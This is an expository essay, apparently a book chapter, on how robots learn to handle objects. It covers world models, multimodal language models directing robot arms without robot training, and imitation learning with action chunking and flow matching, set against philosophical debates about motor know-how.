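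To use this model, a person supplies a picture of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup. The system then looks for the movements *a*₁ to *a*ₜ that minimize

‖*P*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₜ; *s*, *z*) − *z*_goal‖₁

where *s* is the gripper's current position, *z* stands for the features of the current image, and *z*_goal stands for those of the goal picture. It tries many random sequences of movements, keeps the ones whose predicted results are nearest the goal, and tries new sequences similar to those. After several rounds it performs only the first movement of the best sequence. It then takes another image and plans again, so it can correct errors as it goes.

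The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. In three reaching tasks, it brought the gripper to within 4 centimeters of the target, getting closer with each movement. It could also pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, but it needed three pictures showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the final result. It worked toward each picture for a fixed number of steps. People had therefore supplied part of the know-how by dividing the task into stages.

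### Steering around a wall

A model could always predict correctly that a wall will stop a ball and still be unable to steer a robot around the wall. Steering requires predicting what the robot's own body will do, choosing a route that avoids a collision, and turning early enough.

The planning formula compares only the final predicted image with the goal. A route that knocks over a glass outside the camera's view would therefore score as well as one that misses it, provided the arm ends up in the right place. Going around an obstacle can also mean moving away from the goal at first, so if the system plans only a few steps ahead, the detour will score worse than pushing straight on. Predicting a collision would not by itself make the system avoid it, but engineers could add a penalty for collisions or have the system plan further ahead.

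A simple robot can avoid walls without prediction by turning whenever a sensor detects something close, much as Rodney Brooks's robots responded to their surroundings without an internal model. Such a robot could get past a wall even though it would fail every test of hidden objects.

### Predicting video and actions together

Newer systems called world action models learn to predict future video and the robot's movements at the same time. *ZimaBlue* (2026), from Joy Future Academy, presents one. In training, the researchers add random noise to the features of the future video and to the recorded movements, and the network learns to remove it from both together. Because each prediction can influence the other, the network learns which movements go with which changes in the scene. To control a robot, the network starts with pure noise and turns it into a prediction of a plausible future and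 the movements that would produce it.

This system needs far more robot data than V-JEPA 2's planner. It starts from an existing video generator and learns from 120,000 hours of video, much of it filmed from a first-person view. It then learns from about 6,000 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot, and finally from about 300 hours from the kind it will control. The team compared versions with different amounts of this training on 12 tasks, such as stacking bowls and closing a microwave, without giving any of them demonstrations of those tasks. Four of the tasks added flashing lights, clutter or an unfamiliar tablecloth.

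| Training before the final 300 hours | Eight ordinary tasks | Four altered tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing video generator only | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| Plus 6,000 hours from several robots | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| Plus 60,000 hours of video | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| Plus 120,000 hours of video instead | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |

An earlier world action model, DreamZero, succeeded 53.6% of the time on the same tasks, and π0.5, a vision-language-action model, succeeded 54.4% of the time. Those systems had different training, so the comparison can't show which design is better. The comparison within the table is more informative, and suggests that models learned different things from video and from robot recordings. Adding recordings from other robots raised the success rate for closing the microwave from 0 in 10 to 9 in 10. Adding video helped more with tasks in several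 stages, such as moving two pieces of bread to a plate, where the success rate rose from 4 in 10 to 10 in 10. Most tasks had only ten attempts, so the individual figures are rough.

Quick correction also mattered. The full system pairs its large network with a second one about a tenth of the size, which updates the movements more often using the large network's predictions and the latest camera images. With the large network alone, success on the altered tasks fell from 57.5% to 30.0%. Many of the remaining failures involved contact, such as when the gripper pushed its target away, lost its hold or caught the tablecloth.

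*ZimaBlue*'s results show the value of more video, but not how much a robot gains from predicting the future. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, trained otherwise similar policies with and without a prediction task. In simulated tasks with altered conditions, the policy without prediction had a success rate of 71.8%. Four ways of adding prediction raised this to between 72.9% and 76.2%. Features from a newer V-JEPA model gave the largest improvement in one design but made another perform worse than the policy without prediction.

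The benefit also depended on what had changed. When Ma and colleagues moved the camera, all four designs with prediction outperformed the policy without it, by 6 to 12 percentage points. When the robot's arm started in an unfamiliar position, three of the four did worse.

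## Can a language model control a robot without robot training?

The video-trained systems that can move a robot arm all learned partly from recordings of robots. Since the middle of 2026, researchers have tested whether a multimodal language model can control an arm without this training, by connecting it to one and asking it where the gripper should go next. The best models can pick up, stack and fold things this way, but they are slow and often fail when a task requires accuracy to within a few millimeters.

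### Choosing skills and writing programs

Earlier systems kept the language model away from the details of movement. In SayCan, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, the robot already had a list of skills, such as picking up a sponge. For each skill, a language model estimated how much it would help with a person's request, and a separately trained network estimated how likely it was to succeed from the robot's current position. The robot then performed the skill *k* with the highest product:

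*p*(*k* helps | request) × *p*(*k* succeeds | situation)

A sponge on a high shelf would therefore score low even if it was the right tool. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, 2026) reports that SayCan planned correctly 84% of the time but needed skills that engineers had trained beforehand.

In Code as Policies, another early system, the model writes a short program that calls functions people have already written for finding objects and moving the arm. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VIA*, give the example of a function that returns a suitable grasp for a red cube. They point out that the model no longer controls the robot once the program is running, and that these functions often limit what the system can do.

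Tsui and colleagues tested a recent version of this approach in simulation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts for a robot arm and rewrote them when they failed. It eventually solved 84.9% of the 120 tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. But the simulator gave it the exact position of every object, and it could start again any number of times. On another set of tasks, it never inserted a peg into a hole.

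In Butter-Bench, which the company Andon Labs published in 2025, language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner with no arm. They used simple commands, such as driving to a point on a map, to carry out tasks involved in delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks on average, compared with 95% for people. The models had trouble planning routes and handling social details, such as waiting for someone to take the butter, so good motor skills would not have closed the gap.

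In HomeBody, GPT Astra directs a humanoid robot in a similar way. Astra decides what the robot should do next, and ready-made skills produce the movements, so the know-how for gripping and staying upright is in the skills. Astra is probably at fault if the robot fetches the wrong cup, whereas letting the right cup slip is probably a failure of one of the skills.

### One grasp, step by step

To find out whether the model itself has any know-how for movement, researchers have to remove the ready-made skills. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this setup "LLM as policy". It requires that no learned policy come between the language model and the robot, and that nobody train the model further on robot data or on the evaluation tasks. The second requirement does not cover the model's original training, where OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may have included robot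 data, and outsiders usually can't check whether they did.

Zhang and colleagues used a simulated robot with two arms. Each movement goes through the following steps:

1. The model receives pictures from three cameras, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist. It also receives the position, angle and opening of each gripper as numbers.
2. It names a target pose for one or both grippers, which consists of a position in meters, three angles and an opening between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). It has to judge distances from the pictures, because it gets no depth measurements.
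3. Ordinary software works out how to bend the arm. If *f*(*q*) is the gripper pose that results from joint angles *q*, the software looks for a *q* that makes *f*(*q*) equal the target. This calculation, called inverse kinematics, requires the dimensions of the arm but no knowledge of the object.
4. The arm moves. The software rejects targets that the arm can't reach, but it doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid collisions.
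5. The model receives new pictures and the distance by which the gripper missed its target, and it chooses the next movement.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picked up a pair of scissors this way in a trial where the researchers reversed the signs of all the coordinates. On its fourth call, Astra tried to move toward the scissors. The next picture showed the near edge of the table, and Astra noted that it had confused forward and back. It specified a position the arm could not reach, tried others, and made a small sideways correction above the hinge. After closing the gripper, it detected that the jaws had not shut completely, which suggested that they were holding something. It raised the scissors a few millimeters to test the grip before lifting them properly. The whole grasp took 19 calls.

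Astra's instructions listed the new coordinate ranges, which gave it a hint. It succeeded in four of eight trials with reversed coordinates, all in scenes it had solved under normal conditions. The episode still shows correction and recovery, two of the four marks of know-how. But Astra made its correction between movements, whereas a person carrying coffee makes corrections while moving.

The robot's instructions may also supply some of the know-how. In *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026), every model received eight rules for handling objects. One rule was to lift an object 3 to 5 centimeters after closing the gripper and check that it had risen, and another was to change the approach after two failures. Ryle's stupid chess player could recite maxims of this kind without playing any better. A model that follows the rules at the right moment does more than recite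 them, but it did not have to discover them.

### Results in simulation

In July 2026, direct control still rarely worked. Zhang and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which leading models completed between 0% and 5.5% of 40 LIBERO tasks, although they were getting further through them than before. After OpenAI released Astra in September, Zhang and colleagues tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, with 50 trials of each. Astra completed 22.5% of the trials, more than any of the 40 trained robot policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, averaged 19.3%.

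| RoboDojo tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra's lead came from tasks that depend on understanding an instruction or handling a new arrangement. It arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of trials, compared with 4.7% for the best trained policy. In a task based on mahjong, it could pick out the tile that matched the opponent's play but never completed the task, while one trained policy completed it in 90% of trials. Astra poured liquid into a cup in 4% of trials, compared with 42% for a trained policy. The overall comparison slightly favors Astra, which also received a description of each task and how the simulator would score it.

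Other language models did much worse with the same software. GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% of its trials, and DeepSeek-Flash completed 1.9% of a smaller set. So the software that bends the arm can't explain Astra's success, and one model's success is weak evidence about language models in general.

By October several other models had reached similar levels. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them on RoboColiseum, another set of simulated tasks, which is scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit for completed steps. On following instructions, such as picking up the block of a named color, Astra scored 0.99, Claude Opus 5.5 0.97, GPT-6.1 Sol 0.96 and Gemini 4 Argon 0.86. On general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and opening doors, the four scored between 0.39 and 0.47. The trained policies listed beside them scored between 0.63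 and 0.66.

Espinola and colleagues tested six models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks that mostly involve several steps, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. Each model ran at three levels of reasoning effort, and together they made 1,800 attempts. Astra had the highest success rate, 44%, and Gemini 4 Argon reached 43%. The models were better at putting objects into containers than at arranging them precisely. They also sometimes failed to notice that they hadn't finished. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 declared success after putting a ketchup bottle in the basket instead of a can of alphabet soup.

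### A gripper the model can try out first

Hu and colleagues let models check a movement before making it. Their system, VIA, draws a virtual gripper over the camera pictures or a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. The model can click on an object, shift or rotate the virtual gripper, and look at the result from another angle. The real gripper moves only when the model confirms the pose. Hu and colleagues compared VIA with a version in which the model saw the same pictures but had to send each target straight to the robot.

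The experiments used six simulated tasks with ten trials each, including opening a drawer, fitting a square nut over a peg and arranging seven blocks into a rainbow.

| Model | Direct commands | Virtual gripper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.3% | 85.0% |

The weaker models evidently knew a good deal about these tasks that they could not turn into coordinates. Seeing where the gripper would end up helped them much more than it helped Astra. One task was to balance two blocks side by side on a third. All the models worked out that rotating the bottom block by 45 degrees would give the others more support, but most failed to place the upper blocks within the roughly 8 millimeters of error the task allowed.

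Written advice also helped. For five of the tasks, Hu and colleagues explained how they would do each one themselves and listed example waypoints, the successive poses the gripper should pass through. Success rose from 62% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 68% to 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each condition had 50 trials, so Claude succeeded seven more times and Sol only three more. Sol's gain may therefore be due to chance.

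By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one example from a different arrangement of the same task, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with an example in pictures and poses, and to 12.9% with one in words. They suggest that Astra already understood what to do but lacked precision, or that it copied positions that didn't fit the new scene. Their experiment doesn't establish which explanation is right, but it does show that a correct description of a successful movement can make a model's own movement worse.

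### Results on physical robots

When Zhang and colleagues moved Astra from simulated arms, which don't sag, overheat or break, to physical ones, it repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment, so they stopped the tests. Of the 33 trials they kept, one was a complete success. That sample was neither complete nor random, so it gives no reliable success rate, but it shows that Astra did not recognize some of its limits in time.

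*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger physical test at the research group Robocurve. Nine models controlled a two-armed robot on six tasks taken from RoboDojo, with 20 trials of each task for every setting. Software limited how far an arm could move at once, and each trial ended after at most 40 actions. The researchers gave partial credit for the furthest stage a model reached, even if it later undid its work. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%, with Claude Opus 5.5 0.13 points behind. These scores measure progress through the tasks, and complete successes were less common.

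The best score rose between July and October at a rate equivalent to doubling every 53.9 days. That trend can't continue for long, because a score of 48.4% can double only once more before reaching the 100% limit. The estimate is based on a few record-setting models and six tasks.

Hu and colleagues report much better results from a physical robot with wheels and a single arm. Using VIA, Astra succeeded in 24 of 25 trials. It had five trials at each of five tasks: pulling a lamp's chain, moving a toy from a shelf to a drawer, folding a towel, wiping a table and opening a basket. The starting positions varied between trials. In the one failure, Astra gripped the lamp's silver stem instead of its silver chain. While wiping, it moved the gripper aside to see whether the mark had gone. In one trial, holding the wipe didn't clean the table well, so Astra put the wipe down and pushed it with the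 closed gripper.

One failure in 25 trials is consistent, by the usual 5% standard, with a failure rate of up to about 18%. But the trials used unfamiliar hardware, varied starting positions and real cloth, and the result is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can direct skilled movement without further training. Several differences may explain Robocurve's lower scores. VIA let Astra preview each movement, measure depth and use far more than 40 actions. Robocurve also set different tasks, including capping a pen and standing up bottles.

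Trained policies don't necessarily do better in unfamiliar situations. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) compared Astra with the vision-language-action model π0.5 without training either for the tasks. On matched simulated tasks from five collections, Astra had the higher success rate in every collection and completed every task that π0.5 completed. Engineers normally train a model like π0.5 further before giving it a new job, so this comparison shows how the two perform without preparation, not at their best.

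### Where the attempts fail

Du and colleagues also examined Astra's failures one movement at a time. Astra had to write down the intended result of each action, and a second copy of Astra assessed from the pictures whether the action had achieved it. Its assessments matched those of human reviewers for about 79% of a sample of 400 actions, and for more than 90% after the reviewers rechecked the disagreements.

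Of 12,163 failed actions from 12 collections of tasks, about 54% were failures to grasp or hold an object, 22% were unwanted collisions or disturbances, and 16% were failures to line something up. These shares mainly describe one simulated collection, RoboDojo, which accounted for 82% of the failures. Only 0.2% of the failures involved acting on the wrong object or in the wrong order, but this figure misses some mistakes because the judge compared each action with Astra's stated intention. If Astra chose the wrong key and pressed it, the judge counted the action as a success.

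#### Precision and contact

Three in five of the failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed. Astra had usually brought the gripper to the right object but closed it slightly too high or too far to one side, or caught only a rim. It eventually recovered from 64% of its failures to grasp or hold an object, often by trying again, but from only 36% of its failures to line things up, where extra attempts made little difference. Repetition helps when a second try is likely to land somewhere better, which it isn't if the model is two millimeters off and can't see in which direction.

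Stacking bowls shows how much can depend on small details of contact. In Robocurve's test, the bowls were too wide for the gripper, and every model correctly tried to pinch the side wall. But the walls were so thin that the gripper gave almost the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. The five stronger models lifted the bowl slightly to check, and each stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials. The weaker models often let go of bowls they were already holding securely, and none succeeded in more than 25% of trials. On RoboColiseum's version of the task, even the leading models scored zero because they used up their steps on failed grasps at the rim.

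More fingers make contact harder to manage. Huang and colleagues gave Astra two simulated hands with 20 finger joints each. Even with measurements of its finger and palm positions, Astra never got a stable hold on a bowl. Contact can also end a task, as when one model at Robocurve squeezed a pen's curved cap and shot it out of reach.

#### Depth and information about the gripper

A camera picture doesn't directly show how far away something is. Huang and colleagues found that on a physical robot, Astra repeatedly missed the edge of a towel when it had only pictures, but folded the towel after they added a depth sensor. In simulation, Astra succeeded at nine of ten simple tasks with depth measurements and eight without them, a difference too small to mean much.

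Information about the gripper mattered more in these tests. Without the gripper's dimensions and advice about how it should touch things, Astra completed seven of the ten tasks and averaged 51.6 decisions per task instead of 16.7. It tended to keep the gripper at its original angle. Removing the record of earlier attempts also cut Astra's successes from four to two on four versions of a task that involved putting a block in a box. In both failures, it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful movements.

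#### Number of actions and delay

Leet and colleagues found that the models rarely got stuck. They usually chose a suitable next step and made progress until they ran out of actions or made an error they could not undo. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasp attempts. Claude Opus 5 missed only 33% of the time but took an average of 6.7 actions to get into position, which used up its 40-action limit. The test therefore measures efficiency as much as ability, although a robot that takes 20 minutes to stack bowls would be of little practical use.

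There is also a delay before each action. Across 74 matched tasks, Du and colleagues measured a median of 31.9 seconds between Astra receiving an observation and sending its next movement, compared with 0.11 seconds for π0.5. At Robocurve, Gemini 4 Argon took so long to respond that an arm held out in an awkward position sometimes overheated. Such delays don't matter much while a block sits on a table, but they rule out catching a ball or balancing a walking robot, which needs many corrections a second. If a full mug began to tip, the coffee would spill before the model received the next picture.

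A model can avoid some of this delay by writing a program in advance. Zhang and colleagues had Astra write code that moved two simulated hands over a piano 20 times a second. After 33 attempts, including the final test, its program scored 0.90 out of 1 for hitting the right notes in a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". A Chopin excerpt reached only 0.60 after 150 attempts. When the researchers moved "Twinkle" up by two semitones without letting Astra revise the program, the score fell to 0.68. Astra had improved through practice, but what it learned was stored in the program, which fitted the original arrangement of keys much better than the transposed one.

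### Motor know-how or careful reasoning?

One explanation for these successes is that the models acquired know-how about movement during their original training, before they were given a robot to control. That training included vast amounts of text and images in which people handle things, and possibly robot data too. Hu and colleagues conclude that leading models "already possess skills that transfer directly to robot control".

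The other explanation is that the model uses slow reasoning in place of know-how. It recognizes the scissors, estimates their coordinates, works out a pose, leaves the movement to the controller, and then studies the result. An engineer can similarly steer a Mars rover around a rock by studying its photographs, without having anything like a driver's feel for the road.

The pattern of failures fits the second explanation better. Models are good at choosing objects, ordering steps and diagnosing mistakes, which they can do by reasoning about a picture. They are weak where a person would rely on touch or timing. The large gains from VIA's virtual gripper also suggest that the weaker models mainly lacked a reliable way to turn what they saw into coordinates. If the models relied heavily on deliberation, we would expect more reasoning to improve success, and on LIBERO-10 it generally did, though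 by different amounts for different models.

But the interface may prevent the models from showing some of their know-how. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that commands to move to a pose may be unable to express continuous contact or fast motion, and that lacking depth measurements may have limited Astra's precision. A skilled person limited to still pictures and typed coordinates would be clumsy too. Testing people with the same pictures and commands would show how much of the clumsiness comes from the interface.

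The controller also doesn't supply everything that looks like motor skill. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, Astra chose changes to the joint angles itself, without inverse kinematics software to calculate them. It completed eight of the ten simple tasks, compared with nine when the software calculated the angles, and took less time on average. It still received measurements of the joints and a calculation of the gripper's position. Astra could therefore work out how to bend an arm it had never practiced with, but the test doesn't show whether it did so by reasoning or by drawing on something closer to a motor skill.

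A better test would vary the time available for reasoning while keeping the robot and the task the same. It would resemble the Dreyfus brothers' test of Julio Kaplan, who played chess while adding numbers. If a model handled objects nearly as well with almost no reasoning, that would be evidence of a learned motor skill, whereas a sharp drop in success would support the second explanation. Researchers would also need to know whether the original training included recordings of robots, since a model trained on thousands of hours of them would not have gained its know-how without robot training.

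For now, the results count against the view that a system needs a humanlike body to fold an unfamiliar towel. They are less of a problem for intellectualists. In terms of Pavese's comparison with computer programs, Astra breaks "fold the towel" into gripper poses, and the controller can carry out each pose. Neither could fold the towel alone, so whatever know-how there is belongs to the two together.

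## How do robots learn to handle objects from demonstrations?

Vision-language-action models such as π0.5 respond much faster than GPT-6 Astra did when it controlled a robot arm. They get most of their skill from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy movements people demonstrated, usually by teleoperation. Robots trained this way can now fold laundry and make espresso, and some of these skills carry over to a robot with a different body. How well these skills generalize depends heavily on how varied the demonstrations were.

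### Small errors add up

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavioral cloning. If *o*ₜ is what the robot sensed at moment *t* and *a*ₜ is what the person made it do, training looks for the policy *π* that makes the recorded actions most probable, which means maximizing

Σ log *π*(*a*ₜ | *o*ₜ)

over every moment of every demonstration.

Suppose a robot learns to carry a mug past a chair from people who always kept the gripper 20 centimeters from the chair. The robot copies them slightly inaccurately, so the gripper drifts to 17 centimeters. None of the demonstrations show what to do from there, so the next movement is a little worse and brings the gripper even closer. The errors grow because each one changes what the robot sees next. A network that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a wrong label has no effect on the next photograph.

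*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the problem back to a 1988 paper on imitation learning. It also cites evidence that when movements are continuous, changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent errors from growing exponentially. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) prove that a policy with an average error of at most *ε* in the situations the demonstrator met can, in the worst case, fall short over *H* steps by an amount proportional to 2ᴴ*ε*. If the robot simply moves to whatever position the policy commands, the worst-case shortfall grows with *H*² instead.

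The usual remedy is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of movements and the robot carries out several of them before the policy predicts again. On LIBERO-10, the set of simulated household tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found that policies succeeded 19.8% of the time when they predicted one movement at a time and 88.7% of the time when they used chunks.

This is surprising because a robot carrying out a chunk ignores its latest camera images and so gives up chances to correct itself. Part of the explanation is that demonstrators pause. When opening a drawer, they reached the handle and waited several steps before pulling, perhaps to make sure of their grip. A policy that uses only the current image has no record of how long the robot has been waiting. It learns to pull with some probability at every step, so the robot often pulls at the wrong time and ends up in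 an unfamiliar position. Predicting a chunk can avoid this problem when the chunk includes the whole pause.

Chunks also help because they rely on older observations, which tend to be more familiar since the robot has had less time to drift. Lazzati and colleagues tested this with policies that chose a new movement at every step but based it on an image from several steps earlier. These policies succeeded 86.8% of the time on LIBERO-10, almost as often as those using chunks. On a harder tool-hanging task, they succeeded only 51.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for chunks and 28.0% for single movements based on the current image. The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to training on chunks, which teaches a policy to predict each movement from many different earlier moments and works like averaging the predictions of several models.

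### Inside π0.7

In April 2026 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7, a vision-language-action model that works with several kinds of robot. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it produces movement:

1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, along with up to six frames of each camera's history. It also receives the angles of the robot's joints and a prompt.
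2. A vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) processes all of this. It began as a version of Google's Gemma 3, which had already learned from images and text.
3. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, called the action expert, uses the results to produce a chunk of 50 commands. On most of the company's robots, this is one second of movement.
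4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the model prepares the next chunk. A simple controller moves the joints toward the commanded positions.

Most of the robots therefore switch to a new chunk every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Between switches, a robot can't respond to anything new its cameras show.

During training, the researchers adjust the parameters *θ* to maximize

𝔼[log *π*_θ(*a*ₜ, …, *a*ₜ₊ₕ | *o*ₜ₋ₖ, …, *o*ₜ; *C*ₜ)]

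where 𝔼 is the average over the training data, the *a*'s are a recorded chunk of movement, the *o*'s are recent observations, and *C*ₜ is the prompt. This is behavioral cloning with longer inputs and outputs. The biggest difference is *C*ₜ, which tells the model what the person was trying to do and how well they did it.

A network can't list every possible movement with its probability, so the action expert learns by a method called flow matching, which approximates this objective. In its usual form, training takes a recorded chunk *a* and a chunk of random numbers *n*, and mixes them in some proportion *s* between 0 and 1:

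*x* = (1 − *s*)*n* + *sa*

The network sees the mixture and has to predict the direction from the random numbers to the recorded movement, which is *a* − *n*. Training reduces the squared difference between its prediction *v* and that direction:

‖*v*(*x*, *s*, *o*, *C*) − (*a* − *n*)‖²

To control a robot, the action expert starts with fresh random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them in the directions it predicts. In π0.7, it produces a smooth movement in five steps.

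The advantage of flow matching is clearest when a task can be done well in more than one way. If half the demonstrators carried the mug to the left of a chair and half to the right, a network trained to give a single best guess might average the two paths and hit the chair. With flow matching, some random starting points lead left and others lead right. This benefit may be smaller in practice than in theory, since Lazzati and colleagues found little branching of this kind in policies they trained with diffusion, a closely related method.

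### Prompts with pictures and grades

Physical Intelligence's earlier models received only a short description of the task. Ai and colleagues added detail to the prompt because a phrase like "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should grip the handle. They also note that some aspects of a successful attempt, such as how a neatly folded T-shirt looks, may be "hard to express with language alone". The fuller prompt can contain three kinds of information besides the overall task.

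Subtask text names the next step, such as picking up the peeler when the task is to peel vegetables. A person or another model can supply it.

Subgoal images show how the scene should look from the robot's cameras at the end of the current subtask. A separate 14-billion-parameter model generates them from the current images and the subtask text, and makes new ones when the subtask changes or after four seconds. This model also learned from web images and videos of people, so it can generate images of results that don't appear in the robot data.

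Quality labels record how long a demonstration took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given part of it. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a speed near the fast end of the recordings.

The labels let robots learn from clumsy demonstrations and failures. To test this, Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%, with and without the labels. The models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while those without labels could get worse. Bad examples apparently help when they are labelled as bad. They also show the robot in awkward positions that a careful demonstrator would never reach, which should reduce drift.

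A subgoal image is a little like the demonstrations that Stanley and Williamson allow as a way of expressing know-how, since it specifies a result that nobody has put into words. But the image shows only where things should end up, so the robot has to learn from the recorded movements how to move the cloth without losing hold of it.

### New kitchens, a new body and an air fryer

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. It made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes about as well as separate models that had each improved at one of these tasks through practice, and it finished more laundry and boxes per hour. Experiments that involved something new are more interesting for the question of know-how.

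Ai and colleagues tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that did not appear in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, it had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as to move objects, open furniture or clean up spills. It followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or its successor π0.6, although six rooms are too few to show how well it would work in homes generally.

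The researchers also tested whether the robots could follow instructions that reversed what they had done in training. In the training data, robots clearing a table put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. When told to do the reverse, the earlier models tended to keep sorting as they had in training, while π0.7 was much better at following the instruction. The training data also showed robots moving food only from a fridge to a microwave, and π0.7 needed the subgoal images to move it the other way.

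#### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

Most of the recordings of folding came from a small, light robot with two arms. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7's folding on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and heavier and sit at the sides of the table. They had no recordings of these arms folding laundry. On the small robot, people often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 approached the cloth from straight above, which suits those arms better, so it was not simply replaying the demonstrated movements.

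For comparison, the researchers recruited ten of their most experienced remote operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up.

| | Average progress through the task | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

The operators made only 30 attempts, so their success rate is uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points in either direction, and it could differ from π0.7's by more than the table shows. They were also working remotely, with a robot that is hard to control precisely. The result is therefore little help in judging how π0.7 compares with a person folding a shirt by hand, but it is good evidence of cross-embodiment transfer, meaning that a skill learned with one robot body works on another.

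#### Coaching a robot with words

No robot in the company's data had loaded an air fryer, although similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. Ai and colleagues had a person talk the robot through cooking a sweet potato, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Simply asking π0.7 to cook it would not have worked, because the job has several stages and can take five minutes. With the coaching, π0.7 did far better than the earlier models, which mostly failed to follow the instructions. It could also toast a bagel and empty the air fryer.

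The researchers then used the coaching sessions, without any new demonstrations of movement, to train a model that generates the instructions itself. Across five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this model as it had with a human coach.

Words were enough to teach π0.7 to use the air fryer because it could already grasp objects and pull handles. The man who learned to change a light bulb from written instructions also knew the separate movements beforehand. A robot that had never learned to grasp could not have learned the task from words alone.

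#### Why variety matters

To find out where this flexibility comes from, Ai and colleagues trained one model without the 20% of their robot data that covered the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. On short tasks that neither had seen, such as wiping headphones or scooping rice, the model without the most varied data did substantially worse. The one without a random 20% performed much more like the full model.

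This bears on the Dreyfus brothers' question about what a network will treat as similar. In their mug example, more recordings with the handle on the right wouldn't help, but recordings of other handles would. The experiment suggests that variety in the recordings can supply some of the constraints the brothers thought had to come from a humanlike body and needs.

Success usually falls to between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be sure which tasks are new, because their dataset is so large that a similar movement may appear in it under another name. They argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar skills anyway. That is a reasonable view for someone who wants a useful robot, but it leaves uncertain how far the skill extends beyond its examples.

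### What does learning from the web contribute?

π0.7 had learned from web images and text before it received any robot data. Google's RT-2 introduced this approach in 2023, along with the term "vision-language-action model". According to Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, RT-2 represented each movement as a string of text tokens, so a vision-language model could produce movements the same way it produced words. Training on web data and robot recordings together let it apply ideas from the web to objects in front of the robot. But its largest version had 55 billion parameters and could choose only one to three movements a second. Most recent systems use flow matching and have between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

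Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested how much the starting model matters. They turned nine vision-language models into robot policies in the same way, adding less than 1% new parameters, and trained each on the same simulated tasks. Policies that started from random parameters instead almost completely failed on two of the three sets of tasks, so the earlier learning clearly helps. But a more capable vision-language model didn't reliably make a better robot policy, as three of the nine show:

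| Starting model | Parameters (billions) | Calvin (tasks completed out of 5) | SimplerEnv | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3VL-30B-A3B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

On Calvin, models that were better at answering questions about images also made better policies. On the other two sets, these abilities were not clearly related, and the smallest model did at least as well as models many times its size.

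A more telling experiment gave the vision-language models extra training about robots before turning them into policies. One dataset contained 667,000 questions and answers about real robot movements, such as whether an attempt had succeeded. Training on it improved a model's score on questions of that kind by 60%. Another dataset improved a model's ability to point to the right place in a picture by about 20%. But like Ryle's chess pupil, who can recite every maxim and still plays badly, the models did not improve in practice. None of those with extra training controlled a robot better than the original, and most were slightly worse.

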